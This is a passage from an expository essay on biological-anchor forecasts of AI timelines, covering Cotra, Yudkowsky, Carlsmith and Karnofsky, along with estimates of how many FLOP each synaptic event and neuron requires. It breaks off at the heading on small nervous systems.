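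Cotra's model allowed for better methods by halving the compute required every two to three years. Yudkowsky objected that developers would look for a different way to build AI, rather than follow the one she had imagined with less compute. To illustrate, he applied the halving rule backwards from 2021 to 2006, which gives an improvement of about 50 times. By that rule, a programmer with only the methods of 2006 should have been able to match any AI result of 2021 with 50 times as much compute, and to reach a professional level at Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that did it first.

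He thinks this is plainly false, since in 2006 researchers had barely begun to train networks more than a few layers deep. The winning entry in the 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the outputs of 107 models. Its builders could not have just trained one much bigger model instead, because there was no standard way to turn a lot more compute into better results.

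Several people took up this point in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, which Astral Codex Ten reproduces. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm has a range in which more compute helps, beyond which the gains shrink quickly, and that newer algorithms are better largely because their range is wider. Christiano said that with modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 world computer chess championship on about 50 times less compute than the winner, Fritz, and that with modern hardware, it could have spent well over 1,000 times less on compute. Hardware looks more important by that measure, but software looks far more important if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, because the old algorithms can't make use of the amount of compute they would need.

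A halving rule therefore describes how the compute needed to repeat an old result shrinks, and can be badly wrong for a new one. That is a problem for Cotra, since AGI would be a new result. Compute still matters, though. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, pointed out that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour going into AI had grown by only a few, and that much progress in software came from having more compute for experiments. If new methods tend to appear once people have enough compute to try them, compute is still the best single thing to track.

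The history of AI also includes a large underestimate of the compute needed. In 1988, a programmer could write a chess program, adjust a few values and run it, with no separate phase of heavy training. Deep learning later made it normal to spend thousands, millions or billions of times as much compute on training a system as on running it. Someone who had told Moravec to expect methods that needed less compute would have predicted AGI before 2010 and been even more wrong than he was. Yudkowsky has his fictional Open Philanthropy raise this objection and concedes that it has some weight.

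If the method assumed in an estimate would work, better methods will lower the compute required, but if it would fail, the real requirement could be higher than the estimate. Yudkowsky doubted that the method Cotra had in mind would work, which makes it hard for him to claim that her figure was predictably too high. His fictional opponents point this out, and he then makes two separate claims. The first is that biological estimates provide very little information about when AGI will arrive, and the second is that, on his own view of AI, Cotra's dates were too late. After that revision, his argument against biological estimates no longer implies that they err in a particular direction.

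### Exchange rates, sufficiency and forecasts

Yudkowsky's argument works well against a fixed exchange rate, but Carlsmith and other defenders of a loose bound don't propose one.

The argument is compatible with the claim that some number of FLOP is enough. Yudkowsky himself is confident that someone who knew how could build a mind as capable as a human's with fewer FLOP per second than the brain puts to good use, partly because neurons are slow and waste energy. This compares a brain and a machine in a common unit. He objects to Moravec using the compute a perfect designer would need to predict when real designers would succeed. He is more sceptical about training. He suspected that a model like GPT-3, scaled up to Cotra's brain-sized figure, would stop improving long before it reached human ability.

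These objections weaken forecasts the most. Cotra needed the brain's speed, the amount of training data and the rate at which methods improve to be reasonable guides to a system nobody had designed, and Yudkowsky gives good reasons to doubt all of them. But a forecast doesn't need a fixed rate for converting the brain's computation into an AGI's. Any positive correlation between the two is a reason to adjust the forecast a little. Ignoring the brain altogether is justified only if the correlation is close to zero, or if people are so likely to give it too much weight that they would do better without it. Yudkowsky argues for both. He thinks that a long report full of alternative calculations makes a number seem more credible than it is, however many caveats the report contains.

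He also suspects that psychology influenced Cotra's date more than biology did. The writer Charles Platt had observed that forecasters tend to put human-level AI 30 years away, whenever they are writing, and Cotra's date of 2050 was 30 years from 2020. Matthew Barnett tested this on a collection of past forecasts, as Astral Codex Ten describes. A regression on all of them didn't fit Platt's rule well, but the fit was tolerable when Barnett left out forecasts later than 2100, with a median of 25 years ahead. This may be a reason to distrust dates about 30 years away, but a sound biological estimate could also give one.

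Yudkowsky's own position faces a similar challenge. If nobody can date AGI without knowing R, it is hard to see how he can know that 2050 is too late. He declined to name a year, though he admitted that his behaviour implied a median date well before 2050, and he advised people to plan on no more than two years' warning. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted in December 2025, he wrote that he believed Open Philanthropy's timelines had been bad and had controlled where money went. He invited readers to prove him wrong.

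### Does the brain perform a number of operations at all?

Yudkowsky and Cotra disagree about what the brain's computation can predict, but they both assume that the brain performs some amount of computation. Some philosophers reject that assumption. Tim van Gelder's 1995 article *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* makes the case against it using the example of a steam engine's centrifugal governor.

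Van Gelder argued that cognition may be more like James Watt's governor than like a computer that could replace it. The governor kept Watt's engines turning at a steady speed, using two weighted arms on a spindle. When the engine sped up, the arms swung outward and a linkage closed the throttle valve slightly. When it slowed down, they dropped and the valve opened. A computer could do the same job by repeatedly measuring the speed, comparing it with the target, calculating how far to move the valve and moving it. An observer can count the computer's steps, but the governor has no steps to count. The angle of its arms and the speed of the engine affect each other continuously, and the natural way to describe them is with differential equations.

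If he is right, a FLOP/s figure for the brain is as odd as one for the governor. A program that simulates the swinging arms might need a few dozen FLOP for each time step, or tens of thousands of FLOP/s at 1,000 steps per second. With steps a tenth as long, it would need ten times as many FLOP/s. A program that only has to keep the engine's speed steady could check it a few times a second and use far fewer. Each of these figures counts the operations a program performs rather than anything the arms do.

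John Searle had raised a more radical objection in his 1990 paper *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He argued that physics alone never makes something a computer, because someone has to interpret its physical states as symbols. On a loose enough interpretation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern among its molecules would match the program's structure. The usual reply is that the wall isn't running WordStar because it wouldn't respond correctly if somebody typed a different letter. Neurons respond to different inputs in definite ways, so Searle's wall is a weaker objection to counting the brain's operations than van Gelder's governor.

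Van Gelder's objection is serious for anyone who thinks the brain has a true FLOP count. A neuron's voltage varies continuously, and counting the arrival of one spike as one operation is a modeller's choice. But Carlsmith asked how many FLOP a machine would need to do what the brain does. That question can have an answer even if the brain itself performs no operations, just as one can calculate how much computing it takes to control a steam engine.

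Simulating a brain may, however, take more compute than people expect. *Questioning Computationalism*, an essay on whether a computer could "just simulate" a mind, points out that an emulator, a program that imitates an older computer, needs much more powerful hardware than the original. It also considers replacing the neurons in a living brain with tiny computers. Each would have to fire and rewire itself as the original did, and would need a source of power, perhaps one that matched a real neuron's metabolism. The more exactly the replacement has to fit in with the cells around it, the less plausible the project becomes. An AI in a data centre doesn't have to fit in with living cells, so it can omit many of these details. But anyone estimating the FLOP it needs must first decide which parts of a neuron's behaviour matter for thinking, and neuroscientists don't yet agree on that.

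## The case for a loose bound

A forecaster who doesn't know which parts of a neuron's behaviour matter for thinking can still make an estimate that includes every part that plausibly might. The total may be a good guide to how much computation is enough for the brain's tasks, and some people who study the brain's computation claim only that. It is probably more than those tasks require, so it is a poor guide to what an efficient machine would use.

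### Counting bricks

Carlsmith uses a bridge to explain the difference. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge over a river, and the only bridge you can study is an old brick one nearby. If you count 100,000 bricks in it, you can conclude that 100,000 are enough. The minimum could be much lower, though, because the old builders may have wasted bricks.

If the old bridge is steel, you first have to work out how many bricks would do the work of that much steel. You might still be confident that some number is enough, but nobody can give you a single equivalent number until you say what you mean by equivalent. You might mean the fewest bricks that could carry the same traffic, the number in a copy with the same shape, or the number that builders in your town would actually use.

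The brain is like the steel bridge, because it doesn't run on floating-point arithmetic.

### Four meanings of "equivalent"

When Carlsmith began his report, he thought there might be an agreed meaning for statements about the brain's FLOP/s that he hadn't come across. He came to doubt this, and sorted the possible meanings into four groups. He tested each definition partly by applying it to an ordinary computer. A good definition should give a V100 chip its actual speed of about 10^14 FLOP/s.

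**The fewest FLOP/s that could do the brain's tasks by any method** is a single number, but nobody can find it just by studying the brain, because it depends on how efficient an algorithm can possibly be. It is also of little use for predicting dates. A computer faster than this minimum could match us with the right program, but we don't know when humans will write one. Christiano thought the brain might still help us estimate the minimum, because he expected that it does at least some tasks nearly optimally while using most of its resources. In that case, the minimum can't be far below what the brain uses. Carlsmith didn't investigate this.

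**The fewest FLOP/s that could do the tasks in a brain-like way.** Neuroscience is more relevant here, but someone has to decide how brain-like the method must be. A program could divide work between two hemispheres, as the brain does, but use methods unlike the brain's within each one. At the other extreme, it could simulate every molecule. Carlsmith found no principled way to choose a standard between these extremes.

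The same difficulty arises with computer chips. His example is someone playing *Donkey Kong* on a MOS 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s that engineers understand completely. To play the game "the way the 6502 does it", a program might copy the chip's transistors, its logic gates or only its overall architecture, and each choice requires a different number of operations. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), an essay on how much computation a human-level AI would need to run, gives a similar example using the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. PCs of the 1990s could run its games well enough at 25 megahertz, but a programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful copy struggled to run one at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. Another program simulates every transistor in very old games. In 2011, the fastest PC available couldn't run it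 quickly enough to play *Pong*, which came out in 1972.

Some definitions are based on the fewest FLOP/s needed by a system that somebody could actually find. Of these, Carlsmith prefers the FLOP/s of the first human-built system that can do the tasks, because it matters most for forecasting. But to estimate it, we would need to know which research programmes and training methods will succeed. Other definitions use the FLOP/s of a system that a search like evolution would find, or that an engineer "as good as evolution" would build. These are hard to specify, and unfamiliar enough to neuroscientists that he couldn't easily ask for their opinions.

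**Other analogies with computers.** The number of operations the brain performs per second depends on what counts as an operation, since the brain opens and closes ion channels far more often than it sends spikes across synapses. The most promising idea is to imagine an arbitrarily skilled programmer and find the fewest FLOP/s that could do anything the programmer could get the brain to do. This gives the right answer for a V100, since no programmer can get more than 10^14 FLOP/s out of it. For a brain, it is unclear what counts as programming. Teaching someone to read presumably does. If the programmer may also adjust synapses directly, those adjustments must be limited, or the result will be a different device.

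Carlsmith found none of these definitions satisfying. For his own estimates, he required only that the number of FLOP/s be "big enough, in principle", as he puts it in a shorter summary of the report.

### What Carlsmith claims

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s could match the human brain's performance with the right software, though he warns that creating that software may be very difficult. He gives less than a 10 percent chance that matching it would take more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

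His examples of tasks include writing code to solve a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week. The number has to be enough for any one task a human brain can perform, but one machine doesn't have to match the best human at every task. He judges a machine only by its outputs, so one that passed every test might or might not be conscious or have moral status.

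If 10^15 FLOP/s is only more likely than not to be enough, there could be almost an even chance that it isn't. Being 90 percent sure requires allowing a million times as much, 10^21 FLOP/s, and only this higher number is a bound in the ordinary sense.

People who cite Carlsmith's report sometimes confuse the compute that is enough to match the brain's abilities with the compute that is needed. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), which estimates how many digital minds could exist, cites him for 10^15 FLOP/s as the amount "needed to replicate brain-like competence in a brain-like way". That wording is defensible, because his appendix also considers a model with a separate unit for every neuron and synapse, each doing roughly what the original does. His median estimate for that model happens to be about 10^15 FLOP/s as well. But an AI that isn't a copy of a brain might need far less,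 and his estimates don't show whether a machine that performs the brain's tasks has a mind.

### Bounding, not pinpointing

Carlsmith gives no dates. The argument that connects a loose bound to dates comes from Karnofsky and Cotra.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he had heard of Cotra's report. The report "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error on very long tasks, and he thinks they almost certainly won't. He expected useful but narrow systems to attract money, attention and data and gradually take on broader work, without any single enormous training run. The report also treats compute as the only serious obstacle, although developers may struggle to find training data or set up practice environments for important tasks. Unlike a climate model, which is meant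 to include every major influence on temperature, Cotra's model leaves out influences on AI that are easy to name and almost certain to matter.

He still thought it useful because of how much compute it projects. By about 2060, developers should be able to afford training runs as large as almost anyone has suggested they might need, and they will have had 40 years to improve their algorithms and collect data. By 2100, they should be able to afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed. He would be surprised if they still hadn't succeeded by then.

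Cotra similarly argues that her figures matter even if AI develops in some other way. Once a project can afford to train a huge model by brute force, somebody may well build transformative AI by that route or a cheaper one. Epoch AI calls the resulting date a "soft upper bound". It is an upper bound because training one giant model is an unusually crude approach, and it is soft because that approach might not work.

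Karnofsky turned his degree of surprise into probabilities, and said which other views he could sympathise with.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33–90% |

An upper bound on compute supports the lower ends of these ranges. If a sufficient amount will be affordable by 2060, someone who gives a 5 percent chance of transformative AI by then has to explain what will prevent it. The bound doesn't support the upper ends, because it is no reason to doubt that AI will come early, just as knowing that 100,000 bricks are enough is no reason to doubt that 1,000 would do. Karnofsky argues against a probability above 50 percent by 2036 on the grounds that long-horizon training, if it is necessary, would probably still be unaffordable, which is a claim about the least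 compute that would work. He also thinks that people who predict dramatic change have a burden of proof. On most subjects, he would call an event 60 to 65 percent likely if its absence would mildly surprise him, but here he lowered that to 50 percent.

The bound is most useful for answering people who think transformative AI is too remote to consider. Karnofsky wanted to know how seriously to take the possibility that this is the most important century in history, and wide ranges are enough to answer that question. He conceded that Cotra's report gave no reason to change their minds to people who expected AI soon on grounds unrelated to biology.

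### What the bound needs

The argument from a brain to a latest likely date has at least four premises:

- Computers can perform the brain's tasks.
- The estimate of the brain's computation isn't too low.
- Developers can find the software.
- They can use computation at least as well as biology did, or not much worse.

Most scientists accept that computers can in principle do what the brain does. Carlsmith assumes this for ordinary, non-quantum computers without defending it. He lists a few sceptics, including the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Van Gelder's doubts about whether the brain computes aren't a problem for this premise, since a computer could also control a steam engine.

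There is more disagreement about whether the estimate is too low. Carlsmith counts synaptic events, allows some FLOP for each, and finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, but the experts he consulted disagree about how much detail a model needs. Some start with a simple model of the neuron that has had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start with the neuron's full biological complexity and ask for evidence that a modeller can safely leave any of it out. There is so little evidence either way that the result depends heavily on which side has the burden of proof. Carlsmith also warns that the people he interviewed probably leaned towards lower numbers than the field as a whole. Cotra's formula for the horizon hypotheses magnifies any error in the brain estimate. Replacing 10^15 FLOP/s with Carlsmith's safer 10^21 would multiply her estimate of training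 compute by about 60 billion.

The most disputed premise is that developers can find the right software. Carlsmith sets this question aside with the phrase "given the right software". If Yudkowsky was right to doubt that Cotra's method would work at any scale, her calculation puts no limit on the compute required. Karnofsky granted that nobody could be sure of the method, but he thought that something not too different from GPT-3, with vastly more compute and decades of new ideas, would probably succeed. Neither man based his view on biology. The brain shows that a suitable program exists in some form, but not that gradient descent can find it.

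*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* describes two views of how efficiently AI will use computation. One expects AI eventually to be far more efficient than the brain, since evolution barely selected for writing code or inventing technology. The other expects AI to remain much less efficient for a long time, because evolution has filled the brain with finely tuned machinery that programmers will struggle to reproduce. The essay mostly rejects the second view, but gives little support to the first. It suggests, for example, that leaving out smell and other processing an AI doesn't need would save perhaps a factor of two. It treats the brain's computation as an upper limit only for AI that researchers have already spent about three years making more efficient, so the first human-level system could use more.

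A forecaster can allow for some inefficiency by adding a margin, as Cotra did when she multiplied the brain's speed by ten. Such a margin is enough if engineers are somewhat worse than evolution, but not if they are missing a principle that reduces the brain's compute needs by many orders of magnitude.

### Using a bound as a median

Cotra sometimes presented her results as an estimate rather than a bound. She wrote that her probabilities were most reasonably read as a "rough central estimate" of when transformative AI would arrive, neither especially conservative nor especially aggressive. This seems to conflict with the argument that somebody will probably find a way to build it with less compute before then, which would make her dates too late.

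She combined the two because she expected the model to err in opposite directions for early and late years, with the errors cancelling somewhere in between. She expected its probability to be too high for a year as close as 2025, because developers might be able to afford the compute but still lack data, testing or regulatory approval. She expected it to be too low for a year like 2075, because somebody would probably have found an entirely different approach by then.

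Whether they cancel near the middle of Cotra's distribution is a matter of judgement. Her model gives about an even chance that a brute-force training run will be affordable by around 2050. If there is an 80 percent chance that somebody would carry out such a run and that it would work, this route gives a 40 percent chance of transformative AI by that date. For 2050 to be the median, other routes would have to succeed in one sixth of the remaining cases. If the 80 percent is lowered to 50, they would have to succeed in a third of them. Neither figure is absurd, but Cotra didn't calculate anything like this. She said she was mentally combining "a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations" that a more careful analysis would handle separately. Some of Open Philanthropy's advisers remained fairly confident that her probabilities were too low.

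The anchors are similarly ambiguous. A commenter on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a forum post about one review of the report, notes that Cotra could have divided evolution's total computation by however much more efficient she thought human-directed training would be. Instead, she left the figure unadjusted and treated it as a soft upper bound, but she also gave it a 10 percent weight alongside the other hypotheses, as though it were one of several estimates.

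Only the lowest of several upper bounds matters, whereas rival estimates can be weighted and combined. Someone who knows that a journey takes at most three hours learns nothing from hearing that it takes at most ten. If all of Cotra's anchors were upper bounds, there would be no reason to weight them, and a tighter bound from another source would replace them all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one candidate, Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", in a review of forecasting methods. This approach derives an upper bound on training compute from scaling laws, the regular patterns in how AI models improve with more compute, without using biology.

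Cotra's weights make sense if her distribution describes how much compute one particular method would need. It becomes an upper bound when we add the assumption that somebody will use that method or one that needs less compute. Readers who take only her numbers can easily miss this assumption. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 10^36.5 FLOP as its central estimate of the compute required for training, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41, and cites Cotra for both. If her figures are upper bounds, the central case in *GATE* will tend to put automation too late.

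The choice also affects what would count as evidence against her. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s, a soft upper bound of 2050 would have held, while a median of 2050 would look too late. A bound is therefore easier to defend, but it predicts less. It could fail only if AI arrived after 2050, and even then its defenders could say that the bound was soft.

### From running to training

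Carlsmith's figures are for the compute needed to run a system that already exists. Even if they are right, a bound on training compute also requires a premise about how hard it is to find such a system.

Suppose someone knew only that a brain can grow from a recipe as long as the human genome, about 6 billion bits. There are 2^(6 billion) possible recipes of that length, a number with about 1.8 billion digits. Trying them at random would be hopeless, however little compute the resulting brain needed to run. A search becomes feasible only if small improvements in the recipe produce detectable improvements in the result, which can then guide the search.

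In the horizon hypotheses, Cotra applies this guidance right after the brain's speed, by assuming that a transformative model would have a similar ratio of computation to parameters, and a similar need for data, to existing neural networks. Even then, the same running speed is compatible with median estimates of training compute that differ by a factor of ten million, depending on the horizon.

The ratio of computation to parameters isn't fixed either. Cotra's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which did an enormous amount of computation but learned only some of the values in the formula it used to judge positions. A system like that can need a lot of compute to run but little to train, if people already know how to write the rest of it.

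*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* compares the compute used in training with the compute used in a year's work. Raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. For AI, the essay cites an estimate by Karnofsky that the ratio might be several hundred million. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a year's work takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Training would then take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP at the human ratio and about 10^31 FLOP at a ratio of 300 million. The essay offers no firm explanation for the gap beyond the differences between the algorithms.

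Cotra justified the search premise by what she called the theoretical feasibility of local search, which improves a model through many small changes, as gradient descent does. Natural selection is also a local search, and it eventually produced a human brain. This makes evolution the only anchor for which biology provides an example of the whole search as well as its result, although people dispute whether the usual estimate of evolution's computation is really an upper bound.

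## What one synaptic event is worth in FLOP

However a forecaster gets from running a brain to training one, the calculation usually starts with the brain's speed in FLOP/s, and so with a number of FLOP for each synaptic event. Cotra used one to ten. Carlsmith allows anything from 1 to 100, which gives

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

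Scientists can at least try to measure the synapse count and the firing rate. Lennie calculated from the brain's energy supply that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, average 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 under assumptions that lowered the estimated energy used per spike. Electrode recordings often find higher rates, but they may miss quiet cells. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings could overlook them. Experts who spoke to Carlsmith tended to assume 1 to 10 spikes per second. If the true average were 10, the top of his range would rise to 10^18 FLOP/s.

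No electrode can measure the FLOP per event. That number depends on which effects of a spike a computer model has to reproduce.

### What the FLOP pay for

The minimum of one FLOP covers adding the synaptic weight to a running total that represents the receiving neuron's voltage. Artificial neural networks also multiply each weight by an input, but a spike either arrives or doesn't, so the input would always be 1 or 0 and the program can skip the multiplication. The addition doesn't need to be very precise either. Neuroscientists have estimated that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits of information, or about 26 distinguishable levels, and that a neuron's voltage carries 6 or 7 bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, and these take less computing power to process than the 16-bit numbers used for the V100's rating.

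A more careful model also tracks timing. The channels that open at a synapse take time to close, so the current through them rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and two inputs reinforce each other only if their currents overlap. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per event to compute this rise and fall. Two experts in Carlsmith's report thought a model could summarise it with little compute or leave it out.

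The rest of the 100 FLOP is mostly a safety margin. It might cover the randomness of synapses, for example. The chance that a spike releases any chemical from a given release site ranges from under 10 percent to over 90 percent. A program can imitate this by drawing a random number, which takes little compute, although the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thought the brain might control the randomness in more complicated ways.

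Carlsmith counts no FLOP for the time between spikes. Many simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, often once a millisecond. A synapse that receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second gets one every 1,000 to 10,000 milliseconds, so even one FLOP per update comes to 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per synaptic event, and to 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain. He treats the updates between spikes as a problem for engineers to remove, since the synapse's weight isn't changing then. If those updates turned out to be necessary, his range would be too low by a few orders of magnitude.

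### Firing decisions and dendrites

After adding up the inputs, a model has to work out whether the neuron fires. If it has to check each neuron every millisecond, it makes roughly as many checks as there are synaptic events, because the brain has thousands of synapses for every neuron but the checks are far more frequent than spikes. Carlsmith collected the compute requirements of several neuron models and scaled them up to 10^11 neurons.

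| Model of one neuron | FLOP | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold, as in artificial networks | 1 per 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's two-equation model | 13 per ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks ion currents | 120 per 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
| Deep network that imitates a detailed simulation | 10^7 per ms | 10^21 |
| The detailed simulation itself | perhaps 10^10 per ms | perhaps 10^24 |

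He uses the Hodgkin–Huxley figure as his upper estimate for firing decisions and expects that even this is more detail than the brain's tasks require. Izhikevich found that his own model could produce the same varieties of firing with about one percent of the computation. In laboratory tests, other simple models predicted 60 to 82 percent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, a common type of cell in the cortex. But the experimenters injected current directly into the cell body, so the tests did not require modeling the dendrites.

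Dendrites carry signals to the cell body, but they can also produce spikes. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as the cell body. An input's effect can therefore depend on which other inputs arrive nearby on the same branch.

Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a limit on how much modeling dendrites could add to the FLOP count when he was advising Open Philanthropy. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, a model without dendrites uses 1,000 FLOP to add up the inputs and another 10 to put the total through a nonlinear function, such as a threshold. A model with ten dendritic branches does this separately for each group of 100 inputs and then combines the ten results, which takes 1,120 FLOP instead of 1,010. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more of these branches than inputs, and even one branch per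 input would raise the total only about elevenfold.

The argument is weaker than it looks because it compares two models that both process every input at every time step. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs that each spike once per second, an average of one event arrives per millisecond, and Carlsmith's lowest budget allows one FLOP for it. If a program also had to recalculate 100 branches of the neuron every millisecond, that alone would take about 1,000 FLOP each time. Carlsmith says dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about firing decisions.

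### Learning and slower signals

Synapses also change as the brain runs. In the simplest models of learning, known as Hebbian rules, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the two neurons it connects, and each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. Other models give each synapse several interacting variables, so that new learning doesn't quickly erase old learning. Carlsmith estimates, very uncertainly, that these models take 2 to 30 times as much compute as a model with one number per synapse. Several experts used gradient descent as a guide and expected learning to double the compute needed to run the network.

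Slow changes should need little computation, even if they are complicated. In adult mice, for instance, only 3 to 5 percent of the small spines on dendrites, where many synapses sit, appear or vanish over two weeks. For learning, Carlsmith settled on the same 1 to 100 FLOP per event, but allowed that it might take less than 1. The highest estimates come from people who think the brain stores what it learns in more places than its synapses. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that neurons may also adjust their ion channels, which are far more numerous than synapses.

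Carlsmith's estimate doesn't add separate compute for other kinds of signaling. Some neurons release larger molecules called neuropeptides, which drift among groups of cells, but releasing one packet may take about 400 spikes. The brain has about as many glia, its non-neuronal cells, as neurons, so even if each needed as much computation as a neuron, the total would at most double. Electrical synapses, which let current pass directly between cells, are harder to dismiss. A model may have to update them every millisecond, and they would then account for most of the total unless they were about 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to regard them as minor.

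The ranges for synaptic transmission, firing decisions and learning are nearly the same, but the three estimates are not independent. Carlsmith explains in a note that he began with one FLOP per event and observed that multiplying by 10 to 100 would cover the complications he knew about. The upper figure of 100 is his judgement of a prudent allowance.

### From populations to molecules

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 how much computation it would take to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. Their figures, as Carlsmith reports them, appear below with the FLOP per synaptic event each would imply if the brain has 10^14 synaptic events per second, the middle of Carlsmith's range.

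| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s | FLOP per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 10 |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10^18 | 10^4 |
| The chemicals involved in metabolism | 10^25 | 10^11 |
| The states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^13 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 | 10^29 |

Every row describes the same brain, modelled to a different standard. The figures are rough, and the one for spiking neurons even seems inconsistent with the method used for the rest, which would give about 10^19. But a factor of ten hardly matters in a table that covers 28 orders of magnitude. Sandberg and Bostrom polled people at a workshop on brain emulation, and most expected emulation to require a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism. The figures for those two levels differ by a factor of ten million, and the people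 who attend such a workshop may not be typical of neuroscientists.

Carlsmith applied his method to a V100 chip to see how far wrong a modeller could go by choosing too fine a level of detail. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand it might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle, which comes to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its real capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses could lead to a similar overestimate if the brain uses many of them to do one simple thing reliably. There is some evidence of this redundancy, since most of the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons seems to vary along only about ten dimensions.

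A model can also be too simple. If it omits something essential, it won't do the brain's tasks, and its low FLOP count is then irrelevant.

Better recordings might not be enough to find the right level at which to describe the brain. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Kording applied counterparts of standard neuroscientific methods to a simulated MOS 6502, the chip in Carlsmith's *Donkey Kong* example. They could observe and alter anything in the chip, which no neuroscientist can do with an animal. They found interesting patterns but wrote, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, that the methods "do not meaningfully describe the hierarchy of information processing in the microprocessor". An engineer knows that the 6502 is built from logic gates, registers and an arithmetic unit, and so knows which details a copy can ignore. If these methods can't reveal that for a chip with a known design, neuroscientists' present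 picture of spikes and weights may also be the wrong description of the brain. The result doesn't show whether a better description would need more FLOP or fewer.

### Imitating one neuron

One way to estimate how much computation a neuron does is to simulate it in great detail and look for the smallest network that gives the same outputs as the simulation. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) describes the best-known attempt, which Beniaguev first published with Idan Segev and Michael London in 2021.

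Researchers simulated a large pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, including its branching dendrites and several kinds of ion channel. They fed it random spikes for more than 200 hours of simulated time and recorded when it fired. Then they trained artificial networks to predict from the incoming spikes alone whether the cell would fire in each millisecond.

They measured success by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a network gives a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. As a check, they tried the method on a very simple model neuron, and a network with a single hidden unit scored 0.997. The detailed cell was much harder to imitate, and the first network to do it well had seven layers with 128 channels each. It used the previous 153 milliseconds of input, scored 0.9911,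 and accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in the cell's voltage between spikes.

Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, a channel at excitatory synapses that opens fully only if the voltage around it is already raised. The effect of one input therefore depends on nearby inputs. When Beniaguev and his colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer and 43 milliseconds of input scored 0.9913, above their threshold of 0.9910. With the receptors in place, only networks with five to eight layers passed. The cell also became easier to imitate when they confined the synapses to fewer parts of the dendrites.

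Carlsmith extended this estimate to the whole brain. The seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one cell. If all 10^11 neurons needed that much, the brain would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and each synaptic event would be worth between 2 million and 200 million FLOP.

He treated the result as a sign of possible hidden complexity but gave it little weight, partly because Beniaguev and his colleagues had said that a much smaller network might exist. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes one, built around slowly fading memory units and loosely inspired by the biology of a neuron. It matched the spikes of the same kind of detailed simulation with a few thousand parameters, while the earlier network had millions. If the model has 5,000 parameters and uses each in one multiplication and one addition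 per millisecond, it takes about 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^18 for a brain. This rough conversion suggests that most of the 10^21 came from the choice of network.

It also leaves a result ten times higher than the top of Carlsmith's range, or 1,000 to 100,000 FLOP per event. So the detailed cell still looks more complicated than a sum and a threshold. But the brain may not need all of that behaviour. A model can miss the exact millisecond of many spikes and still be good enough if the brain mostly uses average firing rates, and neuroscientists disagree about how often exact timing matters. The target neuron was also a simulation, and nobody can yet record all of a real neuron's inputs to check it.

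Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed testing this more directly by teaching a single neuron a task that normally takes a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could learn one. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though the hurricane can't do everything the supercomputer can.

*The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) varies the number of memory units inside each model neuron separately from the number of neurons, while giving every neuron the same number of synapses. It concludes that how much a network gains from wiring that follows the layout of its sensory input depends on how much each neuron can compute. This suggests that the value of a synapse in a model depends partly on the neuron it connects to, which is a problem for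 any method that assigns the same number of FLOP to every synaptic event.

### Small nervous systems

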